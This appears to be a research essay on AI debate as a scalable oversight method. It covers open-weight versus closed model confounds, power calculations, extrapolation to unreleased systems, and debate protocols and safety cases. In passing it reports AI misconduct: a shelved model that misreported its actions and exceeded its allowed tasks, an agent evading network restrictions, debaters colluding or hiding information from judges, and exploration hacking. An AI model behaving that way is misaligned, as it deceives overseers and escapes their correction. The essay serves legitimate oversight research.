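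Prior exposure to test questions may inflate the honest debater's advantage. Cao and Zhao cite studies that document this exposure especially in closed models, which would bias a comparison in favour of those models. Exposure probably did not produce the 2024 trend, though. When Khan and colleagues' model judge chose between two answers without the story, it was right only 48% of the time, so GPT-4-Turbo had apparently not memorised the answers.

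### What an API withholds

Best-of-N sampling shows why token probabilities matter. In one of Khan and colleagues' examples, a debater must argue that the narrator of a story distrusts a man called Ildwar Gorb. The selector, GPT-4-Turbo, compared each candidate argument with a placeholder that only claimed the other answer was better. It gave the debater's side a probability of 99.98% with one candidate and 95.4% with another. If the selector had returned only the winner, it would have chosen the debater's side both times, and the two candidates would have tied.

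Kenton and colleagues did not have these probabilities, and they also thought it more principled to compare the candidates with each other than with a placeholder. If a study selected arguments by probability for open-weight models and by a simple choice for closed ones, selection might raise persuasiveness less in the closed group. A difference between the two trends could then come from the selection method.

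Retraining through an API also has limits. When Khan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model could process only about 4,000 tokens, but the stories had a median length of about 7,000. They had to cut the stories for training and test the model on shorter magazine articles. The fine-tuned model's rating was between those of the original GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 2.0. Arnesen and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing an open-weight model that could process a whole story.

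Some closed models also hide their reasoning. In both 2024 studies, the debaters wrote private notes that the researchers could read but the judge could not. Newer models such as o3 reason before they answer, but OpenAI's API does not return the full reasoning. Researchers therefore cannot check whether a debater recognised that its assigned answer was false, or whether two models reasoned for equally long. Unequal reasoning could bias the honest debater's advantage in either direction, because extra reasoning may help a debater find the truth or invent a better lie.

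Developers can also change the model behind a name. Kenton and colleagues give a dated version for GPT-3.5, gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, but Carro and colleagues (2025) refer to GPT-4o and o3 without dates. If a developer updated one of these models during a tournament, a single rating would cover two different debaters. Such random errors in measured ability tend to flatten a trend, so they would make the advantage appear to grow less with ability among closed models.

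Developers have already retired some closed models, such as Claude 2.1. They usually retire their oldest models first, and those are often the closed models closest in ability to small open-weight ones. Closed models that match small open-weight models therefore become harder to find the longer researchers wait.

### A matched tournament

Two earlier studies contain parts of the missing experiment. Engels and colleagues compared debate results with a separate measure of general ability and noted that earlier work had tested only a few models and had not explicitly compared judges.

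Cao and Zhao put open-weight and closed debaters in the same tournament. The open-weight DeepSeek V3 won 759 of its 1,000 debates, ahead of the closed Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 718, so the two kinds of model can overlap in ability. Cao and Zhao planned to release all 5,500 transcripts, which other researchers could use to estimate each model's honest-debater advantage. The estimates would be rough because the tournament had only 50 questions, the attackers chose their own wrong answers, and unresolved debates counted as wins for the correct side.

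A better study would include several open-weight and several closed base models that cover the same range of ability. Two copies of each model would debate the same questions, with assigned sides. The researchers would measure ability on separate questions, without any debate, so that a talent for persuasion could not count as ability. They would also need to control for the other differences:

| Possible bias | Control |
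|---|---|
| Concessions | Label them and report the advantage with and without the conceded debates |
| Beliefs | Ask each model the questions beforehand and compare debates where it knew the answer with those where it did not |
| Exposure to the questions | Write new questions after the release of the newest model |
| Different selection methods | Use one open-weight selector for all debaters |
| Updates behind a model's name | Use dated versions and repeat some of the debates at the end |
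| Prompts that suit one family of models | Spend equal effort on prompts for each family, using practice questions |

An open-weight selector can also choose among closed debaters' arguments, because best-of-N needs probabilities only from the selector. Models' beliefs need a separate test because the side a model chooses in a debate may not reflect them. In the 2025 experiments, models often abandoned their own view when they learned that the judge disagreed. Prompts also need checking, because Khan and colleagues found that some changes that worked for Claude models did not work for GPT models. If a prompt suited only closed models, open-weight debaters might format their quotations badly, and an honest debater would lose its best evidence.

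The study would need more than one judge, each ruling on every debate. When Cao and Zhao had seven models judge tournaments between the same four debaters, six produced the same ranking, but the gaps between debaters varied widely from judge to judge. The top debater won 72% of its debates with GPT-4o as judge and 56% with Llama 3.1 8B. Mistral 7B often failed to give its verdict in the required format, and its results barely separated the debaters.

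Both sides should write at the same time, and each judge should read the arguments in both orders. When the sides took turns in the 2025 experiments, the judge favoured the second speaker in nearly all pairings. In their 2026 study, Carro and colleagues found that open-weight judges favoured the argument they read first when both sides had written at the same time.

For each judge, the researchers could then fit this regression:

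advantage = b₀ + b₁ × ability + b₂ × open + b₃ × ability × open

Here "ability" is 0 for a model of average ability and 1 for a model one standard deviation above average. "Open" is 1 for open-weight models and 0 for closed ones. The values in the table are invented.

| Coefficient | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| b₀ | Advantage of a closed model of average ability | 150 |
| b₁ | Growth of the advantage with ability among closed models | +40 |
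| b₂ | Difference between an open-weight and a closed model of average ability | −20 |
| b₃ | Difference between the two groups in how fast the advantage grows | −30 |

In this example, the advantage grows by 40 points per standard deviation of ability among closed models and by 10 among open-weight ones. The advantage is larger for open-weight models at one standard deviation below average ability (120 points against 110) and larger for closed models at one standard deviation above (190 against 140).

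The coefficient b₃ shows whether the trend depends on closed models. If b₃ is close to zero and b₁ is positive, the advantage grows at about the same rate in both groups. If b₃ cancels out b₁, the advantage grows only among closed models. If b₂ is not zero, the groups have advantages of different sizes at average ability, though the trend could still be the same in both.

Even a clear result would not prove that access to the weights was the cause. The "open" variable reflects every difference between the groups that remains after the controls, including who trained the models and for what purpose. To test persuasiveness rather than ability, the researchers could run the same regression with each debater's aggregate rating from matches on other questions.

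### How many questions would it take?

Suppose one group of debates leads to 72.5% judge accuracy and another to 77.5%. This difference of five percentage points corresponds to about 46 rating points. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, with different questions in each group, a study needs this many questions per group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 1,180

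The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The 0.75 × 0.25 is the variance of a single verdict when accuracy is around 75%.

Khan and colleagues used 400 questions for their debates between copies, which by the same calculation gives a 37% chance of detecting a real difference of five points. Kenton and colleagues used 128 per task, which gives a 15% chance.

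Using the same questions for both debaters reduces the number of questions needed, because hard questions lower both scores. If the judge gets one debater's debate right and the other's wrong on 20% of the questions, about 620 questions are enough. Khan and colleagues reused their questions, but 400 would still be too few under this assumption.

### Why more questions cannot replace more models

These calculations apply to a comparison between two particular debaters. A claim about open-weight models in general also has to account for differences between base models. Asking more questions makes the estimate for each model more precise, but it doesn't show how a model outside the study would behave.

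Let T be the standard deviation of the true advantage among base models of the same kind and similar ability. Let S be the error in each model's measured advantage that comes from using a limited number of questions. With m base models in each group, the standard error of the difference between the groups is:

standard error = √(2 × (T² + S²) / m)

At 75% accuracy, S is about 20 rating points with 400 questions and about 12 with 1,180. Nobody has measured T, so the next table assumes 40 points.

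| Base models per group | Questions | Standard error in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 400 | 37 |
| 3 | 1,180 | 34 |
| 3 | Unlimited | 33 |
| 6 | 400 | 26 |
| 15 | 400 | 16 |

With three base models per group, asking unlimited questions would reduce the error by only a tenth, while doubling the number of models would reduce it by almost a third. An 80% chance of detecting a 46-point difference would require about 15 base models per group with 400 questions each, or 13 with 1,180.

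Versions of one model with different amounts of selection cannot fill these places. A study can include them, but the analysis has to group them by base model.

A difference between the two trends is even harder to detect. If ability varies by one standard deviation within each group, the same formula gives the standard error of b₃, and detecting the invented difference of 30 points would take about 35 base models per group. Finding 35 closed models that are still in service, independently trained and matched in ability to 35 open-weight ones would be much harder than running 400 debates for each of the 70 models, 28,000 in all.

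Retraining open-weight models is a more practical way to test a particular cause. Researchers could fine-tune each of six base models twice, including honesty examples in only one of the two training sets. Comparing the two versions of each model removes the differences between base models. If the effect of honesty training varies by 15 points between models, six pairs with 400 questions per version could detect an average effect of about 37 points. Outsiders could rarely create such pairs from a closed model, so they could learn whether honesty training enlarges the honest debater's advantage but not how much it contributed to the advantage on GPT-4-Turbo.

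## Do the measured trends carry over to systems that have not been released?

Outsiders can only estimate an unreleased system's honest-debater advantage by extrapolating from released models. Extrapolating from open-weight models involves two gaps, because open-weight models trail released closed models, which trail the systems developers run internally. Public benchmarks measure the first gap but rarely include internal systems.

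### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

In a May analysis, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap on its index of general capability was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In an earlier comparison, Epoch AI estimated a lag of three months and 7 points.

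The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives 6 to 7 months for cybersecurity and about 7 months for visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The estimate also depends on how the lag is measured. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index used for that comparison, and the best closed model already scored 60.

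These figures suggest that experiments on the best open-weight models could show how debate works at the level closed models reached four to seven months earlier, though none of the figures measures debating skill. Existing debate studies are further behind, because the open-weight debater with the clearest rising trend, Arnesen and colleagues' Llama3-8B, is a small model from 2024.

### A model that OpenAI did not release

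Internal models can differ from released ones in behavior as well as ability. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in the company's tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond the tasks it was allowed to do.

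Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at completing complex tasks. OpenAI separately paused training, evaluation and other use of its most capable systems with tools after an agent got past network restrictions. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls the cancellation a rare case of a major developer withholding a model on safety grounds. It adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations that OpenAI did not name. These accounts rely heavily on a single Wall Street Journal report.

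This question matters for debate because developers test models for honesty before releasing them, so a trend measured on released models may not hold for models that failed the tests. Suppose that each step up in ability adds 40 points to the honest debater's advantage and that honesty training adds 60 points to every released model. Three released models, each one step above the last, have advantages of 200, 240 and 280 points. An outsider would predict 320 for the next model. If honesty training had no effect on that model, its advantage would be only 260, less than the weaker model before it had.

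Nobody has measured how much honesty training adds to the honest debater's advantage. Arnesen and colleagues' debater kept its advantage after training that rewarded both sides equally. Misreporting one's own actions is also different from arguing for a wrong answer that a researcher assigned. The press reports mention no debate tests, so GPT-6.1 Astra is a reason to doubt the extrapolation but doesn't show that the advantage shrank.

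Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that OpenAI plans to use the same base model for later GPT-6 models and train it with rewards for correct behaviour. OpenAI could run debates with both the shelved version and its retrained successor to measure how much that training changes the honest debater's advantage when the base model is the same.

### The main attempt at a scaling law

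Engels and colleagues made the most direct attempt to predict how debate will work with stronger models. In their game, two debaters took turns arguing for their assigned answers over three rounds, and a judge picked the winner. If a task had a source text, the judge could not read it. The team used 20 questions from each of four datasets: TruthfulQA, BoolQ, QuALITY and PrOntoQA.

Thirteen models took part, five closed and eight open-weight:

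| | Models | Chatbot Arena scores |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1236 to 1377 |
| Open-weight | Five Llama 3 models, two Gemma 2 models, Qwen2-72B | 1103 to 1255 |

They modelled the relation between general ability g and a model's rating in the game as a line with a flat section at each end:

- rating = L, if g is at or below g₁
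- rating = L + α × (g − g₁), if g is between g₁ and g₂
- rating = U, if g is at or above g₂

Below g₁, a model is too weak to play the game, and above g₂, it plays as well as the game allows. In between, each point of general ability adds α points to the rating. Engels and colleagues first confirmed this shape on a simple counting game with a known winning strategy. For the other games, they decided whether to include the flat sections by using a statistical criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters.

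On TruthfulQA, the fitted line rose for judges and was nearly flat for debaters. The fit pools open-weight and closed models, so it can't show whether the two kinds follow the same line. The four highest-scoring models were all closed, so the upper end of each line depends on closed models alone. The flat debater line is also less certain than one might expect from 13 models, because each dataset contributed only 20 questions.

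The team then used the lines to estimate how well a weak trusted model could supervise a much stronger one through a chain. The trusted model supervises a slightly stronger model, which then supervises the next, and so on. Every link must hold, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each link:

success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A longer chain makes each link easier but adds more chances to fail. Engels and colleagues chose the number of links with the highest product. For a gap of 400 Chatbot Arena points between the first supervisor and the final system, they estimated these success rates:

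| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which villagers look for a hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI's escape in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Elasky and colleagues report that debate's 51.7% success rate is the highest of the four games at a fixed gap. But this is barely better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games.

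The estimate itself is also an extrapolation. The weakest and strongest of the 13 models were only 274 points apart, so no debate in the experiment had a gap of 400.

### How accuracy can rise with debaters and fall with the gap

The estimated success rates fall as the gap between supervisor and supervised system grows, whereas Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. Both can be true because Khan and colleagues plotted accuracy for a fixed judge, while a gap in ability can also widen because the judge is weaker.

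The next table uses invented numbers. Each extra point of judge ability adds half a rating point to the correct side's lead, and each extra point of debater ability adds a tenth of a point.

| | Debater at 1300 | Debater at 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge at 1300 | 76% | 78% |
| Judge at 1100 | 64% | 67% |

With either judge, verdicts are more accurate with the stronger debater. But accuracy drops from 76% when the judge and debater are equally able to 67% when they are 400 points apart, so the honest debater's advantage can grow with ability and still not make up for a weaker judge.

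Chains lower the success rate further. If each of three links succeeds 76% of the time, all three succeed only 44% of the time. A developer who wants to supervise an unreleased system with an older model therefore needs to know how accuracy changes with both the judge and the debater, but Khan and colleagues' trend covers only the debater.

### When is extrapolation sound?

Extrapolation is safest when the new system is only slightly more able than the models already measured and the judge, task and type of training stay the same. Even then, predictions become less certain further from the data. If s is the typical distance of a model from the fitted line, the standard error of a prediction for a new model with ability x is:

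standard error = s × √(1 + 1/m + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

Here m is the number of models measured, xᵢ are their abilities and x̄ is the average. For Engels and colleagues' 13 models, the formula gives:

| Chatbot Arena score of the new model | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1234, the average | 1.04 × s |
| 1377, the strongest model measured | 1.16 × s |
| 1477 | 1.37 × s |
| 1777 | 2.24 × s |

Predicting 400 points beyond the strongest model roughly doubles the error. This assumes that the line stays straight, which is the more doubtful part.

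The measured trends might not carry over to unreleased systems, partly because tasks saturate. A trend that rises across all the measured models doesn't show where it will flatten. Saturation also makes the advantage hard to measure. With 400 questions, a rise in judge accuracy from 98% to 99% means only four fewer errors, but it raises the calculated advantage by 122 points.

The trend could also break if the capability gap between the debaters and the judge widens. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a format in which two models resolve their disagreement step by step and the judge checks the result. Both formats used GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. With the weakest judge, the cooperative format did 6.3% better than debate on average, probably because weak judges struggle to decide between sophisticated opposing arguments. With two stronger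 judges, it did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. This evidence is limited because the comparison across judges covers only one pair of models.

Carro and colleagues also varied the gap between debater and judge only by changing the judge, keeping Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater. An unreleased debater would widen the gap by bringing new knowledge and new ways to persuade, which weakening the judge cannot reproduce. Experiments with weak judges are therefore an imperfect substitute for experiments with stronger debaters.

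Engels and colleagues assume that both debaters argue in earnest, but note that advanced models might instead collaborate to deceive the judge. Trends measured on debaters that compete would not predict such collaboration.

### Arguments that nobody can refute

In 2020, Barnes described how a dishonest debater can win even when its opponent knows it is wrong. In experiments with human debaters and judges, described in BlueDot's *Debate Update* (an audio version of Barnes's post), a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes called this the obfuscated argument problem and had no solution to it.

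For example, in a variation on Irving and colleagues' prime-counting game, Alice claims that an enormous number x is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. Bob can run a fast test to confirm that x is not prime, so he knows that at least one of her claims about the ranges is false. But the test does not reveal the factors, and no known method finds them in a reasonable time, so Bob cannot say which range to examine and Alice wins.

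In the original game, Bob could count the primes in each half and find the false claim. Debate fails in the new version because knowing that an argument is wrong does not help Bob find the error.

The honest debater's advantage could grow for a while and then shrink as debaters become more capable. In debates about short stories, the honest side can often refute a lie by quoting the story. But a more capable dishonest debater might learn to build arguments whose flaws no opponent can find. Measurements on weaker debaters would show a steady rise, with no sign of the later decline.

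### Does theory fill the gap?

A mathematical proof can cover systems that nobody has measured, as long as its assumptions hold for them. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes.
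2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each combination of true and false subclaims.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process until a person can check the remaining claim directly.

Alice earns rewards for correctly saying whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. Suppose she makes 100 subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each a 1% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true subclaim, where Bob is off by only one percentage point, so she gains almost nothing.

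The method guarantees that an honest Alice can beat any Bob if she knows the answers to her subclaims and her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims rarely change the conclusion. It also guarantees that if Alice is dishonest, some Bob with computing power comparable to hers can keep her average reward low, even if her argument is unstable. A correct but unstable argument therefore loses, which makes the method less useful but not less safe.

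The number ρ describes how stable an argument is. If each subclaim has at most a probability e of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρ × e. Suppose Alice argues that most of the papers on a drug find it effective. If two thirds of them do, ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 do, an error in one of those 50 is enough to reverse the conclusion, so the argument is far less stable.

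Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that training that reaches the right kind of equilibrium produces correct answers with a probability above 1 − 5ε. This requires that Alice's knowledge and the stability of her arguments each fail on at most a share ε / ρ^(d+1) of the questions, where d is the number of rounds of breaking down claims. With ε = 1%, ρ = 4 and d = 3, the theorem guarantees an error rate below 5%, but each condition may fail on at most one question in 25,600. Bob's work could also be enormous, since the theorem's bound on it is about 84 million times larger for ten subclaims per round than for two.

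An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since corrected the definition.

### Stronger guarantees, and what they leave out

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob either shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks a subclaim to examine further.

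Suppose Alice makes a claim that is true only if most of 99 papers support it, and she says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a 25% chance of finding one that doesn't support the claim. If she had named only 50 papers, his chance might have been just 2%, so the rules would let him reject that argument as too sensitive.

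Over d rounds, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is one debate in 64, and about 190 repetitions would catch a lie 95% of the time. If each level has 99 subclaims, checking every branch would take almost a million checks.

Honesty is each side's best strategy in this protocol, whatever the other side does. This guarantee holds for each question, not just on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box and assumes nothing about how the answers to different questions are related.

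Correct verdicts may not be enough if the debaters have other aims. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that a debater can win with accurate statements and still choose which facts to present and how to frame them. In the protocol they analyse, a debater reports probabilities, and the judge tolerates small errors. In one setting, where the tolerance is 1/600, a debater could report 0.501 or 0.499 instead of 0.500 to convey hidden information without losing. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They add a check for errors that persist in one direction, which limits this strategy. Their result is mathematical, so it doesn't show that present models do this, but it does show that measuring judge accuracy wouldn't detect it.

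Training also has to be able to find a good strategy. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters that must learn the judge's standards from its verdicts. They construct problems on which opposing debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. They also find that judge errors can cause disproportionately many mistakes. On some problems, the best learner makes d mistakes with a perfect judge but at least a constant multiple of d × k if the judge errs k times. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, k wrong labels eventually add only about k mistakes. These are worst cases, and the paper does not estimate how common they are.

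Using the theory therefore means answering several questions about a particular system instead of extrapolating from the measured trends. Anyone can check the proofs. Finding out whether the system knows the answers to its own subclaims requires asking it about each one separately. Checking whether its arguments are stable requires examples of them, and checking whether training found the honest strategy requires access to the training run.

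### What a safety argument would need

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could combine such evidence. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs is about an unreleased system, an AI research agent that works only inside the company that built it. The danger is that the agent sabotages research, for instance by producing false results.

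| Claim the developer must defend | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Training taught the system to play the debate game well | Diminishing returns from training, and tests for strategies it avoided |
| Playing well means giving correct answers in most cases | A proof about the protocol, and trial debates that measure judges' errors |
| The error rate stays low during use | Continued debate training on the system's actual work |
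| The remaining errors cannot cause unacceptable harm | Limits on the system, such as an offline data centre that developers regularly reset |

Buhl and colleagues say that nobody can yet make a strong argument of this kind. One major gap is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training cannot reinforce it. A debater might never use a counterargument it wants to hide from people, and its performance would then look as if training had finished. A possible test is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If Alice's reward falls sharply, the original training had not found Bob's best strategies. Only someone who can retrain the system can run this test.

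Developers can measure judges' systematic errors in trial debates on mathematics, where the answers are known, but the results may not hold for questions without known answers. In prover-estimator debate, a debater could also define a term differently in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only one small part of the argument would not notice.

The honest debater's advantage is only partial evidence that debating well means being correct. Even with an advantage of 400 points, a judge would be wrong in 9% of debates between two copies of the same system. The safety case also needs a limit on how often the system's own answers are wrong, and debates with assigned answers do not measure that.

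*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment researchers for often using a safety case to justify a system after building it. Engineers in other safety-critical industries use one throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. For debate, following that practice would mean planning the tests and keeping the evidence from the start of training.

### What outsiders can verify

A developer can let outsiders check some of this evidence without giving them access to the system. If it publishes debate transcripts with the correct answers, other researchers can show the transcripts to new judges, as they already can with Khan and colleagues' transcripts. They can then recalculate judge accuracy and the honest debater's advantage to see whether the result depends on the developer's choice of judge.

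Published transcripts are weaker evidence if the developer chooses which ones to release. Outsiders could reduce this problem by supplying the questions and asking for every debate, including failed ones. They still could not test how the system responds to a new opponent or whether further training would change its behaviour.

Nobody outside Google can repeat the training run that produced the gains reported in the 2026 Gemini experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues. The mathematics problems and the training algorithm are proprietary, and the debater started from an internal version of a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model. Outsiders can still try the same debate rules on an open-weight debater, because the paper describes the rules and rewards, and the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, is publicly available.

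Google could make those results easier to check by publishing solutions and critiques from several stages of training, along with the correct answers. Outsiders could then run the public judge on them and see whether its verdicts stayed reliable. This would test the reported effect on the judge, but not whether repeating the training would produce the same effect.

An independent evaluator working inside a company could test the extrapolation. Before seeing any results, the evaluator would use the trend across released models to predict the honest debater's advantage for an internal system. Two copies of that system would then debate new questions from assigned sides, judged by the same judges as the released models' debates. The evaluator could publish the prediction, the result and the number of questions without revealing the model's weights. Including systems that the company decided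 not to release would show whether the trend holds for models that failed the company's honesty tests.
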